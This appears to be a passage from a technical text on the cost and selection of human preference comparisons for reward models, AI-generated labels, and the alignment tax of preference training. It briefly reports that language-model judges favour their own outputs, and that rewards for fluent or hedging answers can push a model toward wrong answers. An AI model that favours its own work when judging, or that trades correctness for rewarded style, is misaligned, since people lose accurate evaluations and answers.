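Whether to collect several labels per pair depends on what the labels are for. A reward model learns from many comparisons, so random errors in single labels partly cancel out. A second label on one pair costs as much as a first label on a new pair, but the new pair is usually more useful for training because it adds another prompt. Meta chose simple comparisons for Llama 2 mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. When it compared finished models, it had three people judge each pair, and trials with five had not changed the results much.

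Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set, where other items on the same point can't average out an error. They are also the only way to learn whether people disagree about a particular pair. A developer can save money by collecting them only where they are likely to matter. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, one person's rating picked the same winner as the whole panel for 76% to 78% of the prompts with the largest difference between answers, as measured by an AI rater, and for 49% to 52% of those with the smallest. The researchers suggest two raters for prompts with the largest difference and three for the rest.

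### More features need more comparisons

The number of comparisons needed also depends on how many things about an answer affect people's choices. In the simplest kind of reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and training estimates the weights. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several models, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3.

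They also give the statistical information in one comparison. For a single feature it is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. A comparison says nothing about a feature that both answers share equally. If every choice depended on length, a developer could collect a million comparisons between answers of the same length and learn nothing about it.

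If d features vary independently and new answers resemble the ones people judged, the variance of the predicted gap between two new answers is roughly d / (n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is how often people pick the better answer. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same precision. If p is about 72%, p × (1 − p) is 0.2. Estimating gaps with a standard error of 0.25 then requires about 800 comparisons for 10 features and about 328,000 for 4,096, the number in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With that error, the estimate of a true gap of 1, where people choose the better answer 73% of the time, would typically fall between 0.75 and 1.25, which corresponds to people choosing the better answer 68% to 78% of the time.

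In practice, developers need fewer comparisons than this, because most of the features have little to do with people's preferences and the language model has already learned much of what makes text good. Christiano and colleagues taught a robot to backflip with only 900 comparisons, but a backflip has few features that matter. Teaching an assistant to answer one kind of question briefly and another thoroughly adds features that matter, and the developer has to collect comparisons that vary each of them.

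### Close calls are expensive

Decisive comparisons usually teach a reward model more, up to a point. Take a single feature, such as whether an answer cites a source, and suppose that one answer in every pair has it and the other lacks it. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the weight of that feature with a standard error of 10% is

n = 100 / (p × (1 − p) × gap²)

where the gap is the difference in scores that the feature makes.

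| People who choose the better answer | Gap in score | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 510 |
| 92% | 2.4 | 230 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 480 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2,100 |

At 55% agreement, random variation hides most of the effect. At 99.9%, almost everyone agrees, so the choices show that the gap is large but not how large. Liu and colleagues also note that nearly certain outcomes add little information. Estimating the gap takes the fewest comparisons when about nine people in ten agree. The table assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds. If some annotators click carelessly, the last two rows get worse, because a few mistaken choices can make the gap look much smaller.

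A subtle preference that shows up in only 55% of choices takes about 44 times as many comparisons to detect as a clear one. Meta's data for Llama 2 show that subtle preferences are also harder for a reward model to predict. When annotators had called an answer significantly better, the helpfulness reward model gave that answer the higher score 80.7% of the time. When they had called it only negligibly better or were unsure, the figure was 54.7%, close to chance.

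Annotators also marked more and more pairs as nearly equal over the 14 batches, because the model had improved and both answers were now often good. They had more to read as well, because the average conversation with its answer grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. Each later comparison therefore probably took longer and improved the reward model less. Even so, accuracy was still rising with more data when the collection ended.

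### What nuance and change add to the bill

A simple survey calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a short answer to a long one, to within 5 percentage points either way with 95% confidence. In the hardest case, an even split, this takes

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 comparisons

Suppose the preference differs between five contexts, such as medical questions and small talk, and between four groups of people. Because tastes change, the developer also wants a new estimate four times a year. Estimating each of the 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations separately would take 30,720 comparisons a year, or 384 for each.

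| Price per comparison | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $3,072 |
| $0.70 | $21,504 |
| $1 | $30,720 |
| $10 | $307,200 |

The first two rows are prices for simple crowd work, and the last two are the prices Lambert gives for 2026. Each row covers one question about one quality. Ten qualities, each with its own comparisons, would cost ten times as much. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the cost.

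This is a worst case because it treats the cells as if they had nothing in common, whereas a reward model can share information between them. If each context, group and quarter shifts the preference by a fixed amount, the developer has to estimate only 11 numbers instead of 80: one baseline, four shifts for contexts, three for groups and three for quarters. About 4,200 comparisons would then give the same average precision, at a cost of $420 to $3,000 for crowd work. The saving disappears where the shifts don't simply add together, for instance if one group wants short answers only to medical questions. Such combinations are much of what people mean by nuance, and a developer needs data to know which of them matter.

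The calculation also understates the margin of error because it assumes that every comparison is independent, when developers usually collect many from each person. If 20 people supply the 384 comparisons in a cell and each person's choices have a correlation of only 0.1, the comparisons carry as much information as about 136 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 to 8.4 points. More labels from the same 20 people would do little to reduce it, so the developer has to recruit more people. Recruiting enough from a small group may be harder than paying for the labels.

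Change over time can raise the cost by more than the factor of four in this example, which assumes that preferences stay fixed within each quarter. If they drift continuously, the error bound that Son and colleagues proved shrinks more slowly with extra data.

### Costs beyond labelling

The price per comparison leaves out much of the work. Before labeling starts, the developer and the data company have to agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

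Annotators need training and checking. Bansal and colleagues showed workers solved examples and made them pass a qualification before the task. Broukhim and colleagues included a pair in which one answer was nonsense, and excluded the 12 of their 106 participants (about 11%) who preferred it. Raters in the same study became faster with practice over a session of 20 pairs while their scores stayed stable, which suggests they weren't just getting careless.

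Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while it and the data company are still adjusting the instructions. If the batches are equal and the buyer discards the first two, each remaining comparison costs 50% more. The buyer aims to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without the software and tests to use each batch as it arrives can't correct problems in time, and may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

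It is also hard to buy all the comparisons at once, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's answers change. Meta therefore had annotators compare answers from the latest versions of Llama 2 before each new round of training, and went through five versions. Each new version was less likely to write the answers in the earlier comparisons, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Meta still found the old comparisons useful enough to keep in the training data, along with public datasets, which it did not see harm the reward model.

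Developers can rarely wait until the final model is ready to collect comparisons, because data companies schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Developers therefore have to commit to dates and a budget before they know which model the comparisons will be about. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used in a finished model.

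## Ways to need fewer human comparisons

Some of the comparisons that developers pay for barely improve the reward model because it could already have predicted the results. Developers can spend less by choosing pairs more carefully, which researchers call active selection. They can also derive several comparisons from one judgement or use a language model as the judge. Each method infers some preferences instead of asking people about them, so the saving is real only if the inferences are correct. They are more likely to be wrong when preferences differ between contexts or change over time.

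### Choosing which pairs to label

In active selection, the developer fits a reward model to a small set of comparisons, uses it to predict people's choices on a large pool of unlabelled pairs, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Annotators label a batch of the pairs that should improve the model most, the developer refits the model, and the process repeats until the budget is spent. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by training several reward models and showing annotators the clips on which the models' predictions varied most, though in some tasks this made the results worse.

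Estimating the uncertainty is the hard part, because a reward model gives a score without a margin of error. Training several models gives a rough margin, but each one requires more computation. The Laplace approximation requires less. It trains one model and calculates how far the weights could move before the model fits the labels noticeably worse. If a weight can move far without worsening the fit, the data leave its value uncertain.

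A prediction near 50% can mean that the model knows too little or that people really are divided. Suppose five reward models predict that people prefer answer A with probabilities of 90%, 20%, 80%, 30% and 80%. On another pair, all five predict 60%. The average is 60% in both cases, but only the first pair is worth a label. A rule called information gain captures the difference:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

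H is the entropy of a choice, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. The first pair has an expected gain of 0.27 bits. The second has none because all the models already agree that people split 60–40. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared information gain with two simpler rules on simulated robot tasks, using five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule with which all five did at least as well on average as random selection.

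### Why Zhao and Jun reject the standard criteria

Many researchers choose comparisons using rules from the statistics of experimental design, where the best-known criterion is D-optimal. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features and picks the comparisons that leave the smallest region of plausible weights. Suppose the existing comparisons hold 100 units of information about the weight of length and 4 about the weight of citations. If the two features vary independently, the D-optimal rule maximises the product, which is now 400. Adding one unit on length raises it to 404, while adding one on citations raises it to 500, so the rule picks a pair that differs in citations. When many features overlap, the rule maximises the determinant of a matrix instead of the product. A related criterion, G-optimal, reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair.

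Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria look only at how wide the uncertainty is. A reward model that has to predict which answer people prefer needs the right sign for the gap between the two scores, and a wide margin of error doesn't matter if the whole range lies on one side of zero. In this example, the margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of the range:

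| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

A rule based on width would pick pair A, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair B, which has the highest value in the last column. Their rule also differs from picking the closest call, because a close call with a very narrow margin may already be settled.

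Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based on width. Suppose there are 100 pairs with no features in common, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs about 10,000 labels to get every sign right because it spreads them almost evenly, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200 because it stops asking about a pair once the winner is clear.

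Half of those 200 labels go to the pair with the gap of 0.1, where people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Getting this pair wrong would do little harm on its own, but under Zhao and Jun's goal it matters as much as a pair on which 95% of people agree. That may still suit a developer who cares about tone and style, where many preferences are close calls. However, the goal has no way to separate a subtle preference worth learning from a difference nobody cares about.

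Their experiments used real people's choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They took features from a small language model and trained only the final layer, which turns them into a score. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons their rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other rules. The D-optimal rule did well early and then improved little, while picking the closest calls started slowly and caught up. They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models judged the results. Their rule did better on average in every comparison, but some confidence intervals included zero.

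### Clear differences or close calls

The largest recent test for language models suggests the opposite. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and then selected two of the answers for comparison. It estimated each answer's score and uncertainty with a group of small networks, updated after every batch of labels. A language model labelled the pairs by scoring both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

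They tested each selection rule by training two new models on the pairs it had chosen. One had 8 billion parameters and was trained with DPO, then tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The other was a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2. The table shows each model's gain over its starting score, in points out of 100.

| How the two answers were chosen | Average gain, DPO model | Gain, reward model |
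|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both probably good (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large expected gap gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full original dataset. Random selection also worked fairly well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that these models benefit more from variety than from large gaps. The method in the last row needs no labels because it assumes that the large model's answer is better. It did best for DPO but worst for the reward model, which suggests the same.

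More than half of the DRTS rule's lead over random selection in the DPO tests came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. The lead also depended on the training method, since random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets. DRTS saves labels but not computing, since every prompt still needs 30 answers.

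Zhao and Jun's close calls and Melikidze's clear differences can both be good choices because the studies have different goals. Zhao and Jun want to know which answer people prefer on each pair in a fixed pool. For DPO, pairing a good answer with a bad one gives training a clear direction, and large gaps also produce fewer wrong labels. But comparisons between the best and worst of 30 models mostly teach general quality. They probably contain little about whether people want a brief or a thorough answer to a medical question, and the benchmarks would not detect that gap. Someone collecting data on such preferences shouldn't expect to need only a sixth of the labels.

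### Bayesian selection

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model, about 512 weights. For each prompt, the method samples a plausible set of weights and takes the answer that scores highest under it. It then chooses a second answer based on how strong that answer is and how uncertain its chance of beating the first is. A weight α sets the balance between the two, from 0 (only uncertainty counts) to 1 (only strength counts).

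| Comparisons | Random pairs | Best selected pairs | Best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 | 1 |

The percentages show how often the reward model predicted the preferred answer on new prompts. In the smaller test, every value of α beat random pairs, by between 1.6 and 3.6 points. The larger gain comes from a single run in which the random baseline did worse than it had with fewer comparisons, so part of the gain may be luck. Cercola and colleagues also picked the best α after seeing the test results. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model chose the preferred answers instead of human annotators, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a large model would learn from people. Melikidze and colleagues found that a closely related rule, DTS in the table above, did worse than random on both measures.

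### Selection with real annotators

Zhou and Biyik tested active selection on real people's choices, but their main experiments used synthetic labels, roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. These experiments trained reward models for simulated robots, using 8 initial comparisons and 60 more chosen one at a time. Active selection clearly beat random selection with three of the five ways of estimating uncertainty. Its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.077) with Zhou and Biyik's own method, which tracks uncertainty within a reduced set of 200 numbers.

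Zhou and Biyik then replaced the synthetic labels with choices that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the choices well. They think this is probably because the workers had different preferences, while the methods assume one annotator with one set of preferences. They did not test this, so carelessness could also explain it. The experiments also used simulated robots and small networks, and Zhao and Jun did find a gain from active selection on human choices about text. Still, results from studies that use a model in place of annotators, as those by Melikidze and Cercola did, may not hold for people, because such a model has one consistent set of preferences.

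Disagreement could also misdirect the selection of pairs to compare. If half the annotators firmly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the gap is zero, and no number of labels will show which answer wins. Zhao and Jun exclude such pairs by assuming that every gap differs from zero. With real annotators, their rule would keep selecting the pair until its margin had shrunk below those of the others. A developer who didn't record who made each choice would pay repeatedly for the same even split.

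Changes over time cause the opposite problem, because a selection rule stops sampling a pair once the estimated preference is fairly certain. In the earlier example, people chose the long answer 80% of the time for 80 weeks and then only 20% of the time. By week 80, a rule like Zhao and Jun's would have stopped sampling that pair, and the reversal would go undetected unless the rule was still sampling related pairs. Random selection would detect it sooner. One remedy is to let the uncertainty grow again as labels age. Zhou and Biyik's method does something like this by adding a little noise to the weights at every step, but they did not test it on changing preferences. A simpler remedy is to reserve part of every batch for random pairs and for pairs that people have judged before.

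### Judging several answers at once

Annotators can also produce more comparisons from the same amount of reading. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, while judging six separate pairs requires reading twelve answers. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting people compare whole groups of short videos of a simulated robot. The screen arranges the videos in a circular tree, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. The software turns this judgement into as many comparisons as the larger group has members, so comparing a group of eight with a group of five gives eight comparisons.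 The researchers first tried using every possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, but the trained robots often got stuck in poor behaviour.

In an evaluation, experts gave 86.7% more preferences with this interface than with ordinary pairs. If the working time was the same, each comparison took about 46% less time. The researchers also used the interface to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip with 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes.

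However, comparisons taken from a group judgement seem to be worth less than separate ones. Kompatscher and colleagues ran a simulation on six tasks with a simulated user. When every format produced the same number of comparisons, groups chosen by the software led to worse results than pairs (p = 0.035). Groups chosen by the simulated user led to better results than pairs, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.078). This suggests that the benefit of group judgements comes more from people choosing a good spread of examples than from the number of comparisons. The simulated user chose groups by their true rewards, which real people can only estimate from watching.

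The method would probably save less time on text, because people can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over but have to read eight long answers one after another. The software also applies a user's verdict on a group to every comparison it draws from that group, even if one answer in the losing group was better. And all the comparisons come from one person in one situation, so they show little about how preferences vary. The method does make it easier to learn one person's taste in detail, which could help when that taste changes and the developer has to start again.

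### Labels from a language model

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator. It receives the prompt, two answers and written instructions, and chooses one of the answers. The developer then trains on these labels as it would on human ones.

Google's *RLAIF* (2023) estimated that a label cost about $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person, a factor of eleven. By Lambert's 2026 prices, the ratio has grown to more than a hundred. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those from a reference model 71% of the time, and preferred summaries from a model trained on human labels to the reference 73% of the time. Raters split evenly when they compared the two trained models directly. Results on helpful dialogue were also similar. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training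 on human labels.

Later tests show more clearly where the two kinds of label agree. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, list how often two models from 2024 picked the right answer on several benchmarks:

| Type of test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat, safety and reasoning | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| PPE Preference: real human preferences | 67.7% | 67.3% |
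| PPE Correctness: one answer clearly correct | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| JudgeBench: difficult pairs from other evaluations | 59.8% | 64.8% |

Agreement of 68% with human preferences is similar to the rates of agreement between people that Casper and colleagues collected. On such data, one AI label is therefore roughly as useful as one human label. But the majority label from several people is more reliable than one person's label, whereas three labels from the same model may all contain the same mistake.

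Such mistakes often favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and people. If a developer uses one model to both write and label answers, the labels can favour its style simply because it is the model's own, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

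AI labels work best when the developer can write down what the answers should be like. If the standard changes, the model can relabel the whole dataset under the new instructions. At under a cent each, relabelling the 30,720 comparisons from the earlier example would cost less than $307. It is also cheap to use different instructions for medical questions and small talk.

But the developer still has to find out what the instructions should be. An AI label reflects the text and feedback the model was trained on, up to a cutoff date, plus whatever the prompt adds, so it doesn't measure what people want now. A labelling model whose data ended in January 2018 would still have chosen "Jacob Zuma" as South Africa's president a month later, after Zuma had left office. A fixed labelling model will also keep applying the same standard while people's standards change, so its labels will look steady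 whether or not they are still right.

Developers can check AI labels against a small sample of new human comparisons. About 384 are enough to estimate the overall agreement rate to within 5 percentage points. If developers suspect that the labelling model is less accurate for some groups or contexts than others, each one needs a separate sample, and checking them all would cost as much as having people label the data. AI labels save the most money when developers have reason to expect similar errors across groups and contexts, which is least likely for subtle preferences.

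### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on 26 million of them, using both human and AI labels. People took part only in the first stage, which produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models labelled some of those too, so people verified less than 4% of the final dataset.

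The researchers wanted annotators to judge each pair carefully. A language model first drafted a guideline for the pair, describing what a good answer should do. Annotators could look up facts, had to use a search engine when the task involved fact-checking, and used a language model to run any code. They made the final decision themselves and corrected the guideline where necessary.

Each round used these verified pairs to find where the reward model was weak. For each verified pair the model got wrong, the software retrieved the eight most similar unverified pairs. It retrieved four if the model was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The software showed them the two answers in random order and combined their votes, so that no single model's bias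 would decide the label. This form of active selection uses known errors instead of estimated uncertainty.

The second stage involved no people. A pair stayed in the dataset if the reward model's prediction was confident and matched the existing label. Language models and the reward models did the rest of the filtering.

One of the resulting reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2% across seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 79.3%. All the new models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers found that changing the loss had not consistently improved earlier models. They also trained models on different versions of the data and concluded that careful curation mattered as well as quantity.

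On the benchmark of real human preferences, the gain was smaller, from 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model to 70.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Some of the remaining error may come from disagreement between people, which no single score can predict.

The automatic filtering may also remove some of that disagreement from the training data. A reward model that has learned the majority's choices treats an unusual preference as a labelling error. The same would happen to a new preference if most of the verified pairs were older. Liu and colleagues already use a language model to mark how controversial each pair is, and they give annotators different guidelines for the controversial ones. A developer who wanted to keep minority preferences could have several people label each controversial pair and record how their choices split.

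## What preference training does to other capabilities

Preference training can make a language model worse at tasks that no annotator compared, such as translating a letter or finding a figure in a report. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* argues for keeping the tax low because a high one would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

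### How a reward can outweigh a correct answer

In theory, preference training multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(reward / β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to a factual question 60% of the time and a wrong but more fluent one 40%. Annotators didn't check the fact and preferred the fluent answer, so the reward model scores it 1 and the correct answer 0.

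| Penalty weight β | e^(1/β) | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.83 |

With β = 1, the wrong answer has a weight of 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and the correct answer has a weight of 0.6, so the wrong answer's probability is 1.09 / 1.69, or 64%. The wrong answer is more likely than the correct one when β is below about 2.5. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 15,000.

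The model in this example has not lost the fact. It already leaned towards the correct answer, but the reward outweighed that lean. InstructGPT shows a mild version of this. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. OpenAI's researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

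A model trained on chat comparisons could get worse at translation because it uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes friendly answers more likely also shifts its translations a little. The formula doesn't account for this, because it keeps the relative probabilities of two translations the same whatever β is if the reward model scores them equally. The KL penalty does little to stop the shift, because developers calculate it on answers to the training prompts, and few of those may ask for a translation.

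### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI found that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD (questions about a passage of text), DROP (similar questions that also require counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text), and French-to-English translation.

Increasing the KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model gave similar results. Mixing the preference updates with updates on ordinary pretraining text worked better. With the right amount of this text, the mix reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP and lowered the reward only slightly, probably because pretraining text covers far more than the training prompts do. On the full set of tests, however, the models trained this way still trailed GPT-3 on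 DROP, SQuAD and translation, though they beat it on HellaSwag.

InstructGPT's users probably noticed little of this. Only 2.6% of the customer prompts in OpenAI's reward-model data were questions about a supplied text, the task SQuAD and DROP test, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text. On prompts like these, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model can therefore score worse on a reading test while becoming more reliable at a related task.

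### Averaging the old and new weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the abilities a model lost after supervised training, so its results leave out any losses during supervised training. The model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, it wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those. Its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

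They tried many remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and restricting how many weights training could change. Each reduced the loss of ability, but each also reduced the reward. The best trade-off nearly always came from averaging the weights from before and after preference training:

averaged weight = α × new weight + (1 − α) × old weight

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 after, averaging the two with α = 0.4 gives 0.54. The averaging happens after training, so a developer can try many values of α without retraining the model.

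Averaging also beat a heavier KL penalty in tests with PPO. Replaying pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest replay used only about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the model's pretraining data, so it probably didn't cover many of the abilities it was meant to protect.

Lin and colleagues think averaging works because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can draw on both. This should help most in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features. When they averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. They then gave each third of the network its own value of α and applied the method to two finished 7-billion-parameter models:

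| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Same, averaged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose, but only by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and GPT-4 judged the wins. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it does not reduce alignment. By their own formula, though, that setting would undo four fifths of the preference training, so they may mean that 0.2 is the share of the old weights.

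In their experiments with more than 20 PPO runs, lowering the penalty weight β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward. Signs of collapse included refusals to answer and incomplete sentences.

### Which comparisons do the damage

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the data. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the drop in a model's average score on five tests of general knowledge, following instructions, science, code and school mathematics. It defines alignment gain as the rise in the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

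They trained two models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. These are the results in points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness comparisons:

| Training data | Forgetting | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| A random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| The 5% their method selected | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the comparisons removed 80% of the forgetting and kept 81% of the gain. Carefully selecting the 5% reduced forgetting by only another 0.15 points, but it raised the gain well above the full dataset's. Forgetting was lower in every case for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 1.49 points with all the data, 0.70 with a random 5% and 0.13 with the selected 5%.

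The method selects pairs of answers by three properties. One is how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other before training, measured by the average probability of each word. Kim and colleagues tested this property by dividing the pairs into five equal groups and training a separate copy of Llama on each. They had found that a lean towards the preferred answer did more harm than a lean towards the rejected one, so they gave it three times as much weight.

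| Strength of the model's existing lean | Forgetting | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| Strongest fifth | 3.48 | 1.75 |

All five copies trained on the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The model learns little from a pair it already ranks the way the annotators did, but training on that pair still changes its weights. If the model strongly favors the response the annotators rejected, the weights have to change a lot to reverse that ranking.

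The second property is the difference in length between the two answers. DPO adds up probabilities over every word, so pairing a long answer with a short one can produce a large update that is mostly about length. Forgetting was 0.38 points in the fifth of pairs with the smallest length differences and 2.19 in the fifth with the largest, while the alignment gain was almost the same. The third property is how much vocabulary a pair shares with the general tests. It did not predict forgetting, but the pairs with the least shared vocabulary gave more than twice the alignment gain of those with the most (3.80 against 1.67).

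Alignment gain is a weak measure of whether people would like the trained model, because it compares the probabilities of existing answers and nobody judges what the trained models write. Llama gave the less harmful answer the higher probability in 45% of pairs before training and in 56% after training on the selected data. The measure also partly reflects length, since the probability of a whole answer falls with every extra word.

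### Models that lost little or gained

Preference training seems to harm other capabilities less in larger models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models on many tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams as 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after.

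The same report shows that GPT-4's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right quite well before post-training and less well afterwards. Exam scores don't show this loss. It can happen as in the worked example, where the probability of the wrong answer rose from 0.40 to 0.83 because of how the answer reads, without any new information about the fact. But post-training included more than training on comparisons, so the report doesn't show which part of it caused the change.

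Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe how the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its assistant on 221,866 comparisons. GPT-4 graded the version with 32 billion parameters on a scale from 1 to 10, once after supervised training alone and once after each kind of preference training:

| Task | Supervised only | With DPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
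| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Logic | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| All tasks | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

The gains are largest where style matters most, and performance on professional knowledge fell slightly. Some of the gain may come from length, because DPO raised the average answer from 306 to 411 tokens and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Human judges also preferred the PPO version to the supervised one, choosing it in 30% of comparisons and the supervised one in 15%, with the rest tied. In mathematics, however, the split was only 16% to 14%.

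Averages like these can hide small failures that matter in a product. After preference training, the model sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software has to read. It also called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM, the name it had learned in supervised training. Hou and colleagues think the preference prompts didn't cover such cases or the reward model couldn't judge such details. To fix this, they also trained on a small set of human-written examples during preference training, much as OpenAI had done with pretraining text.

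### What supervised training and checkable answers do

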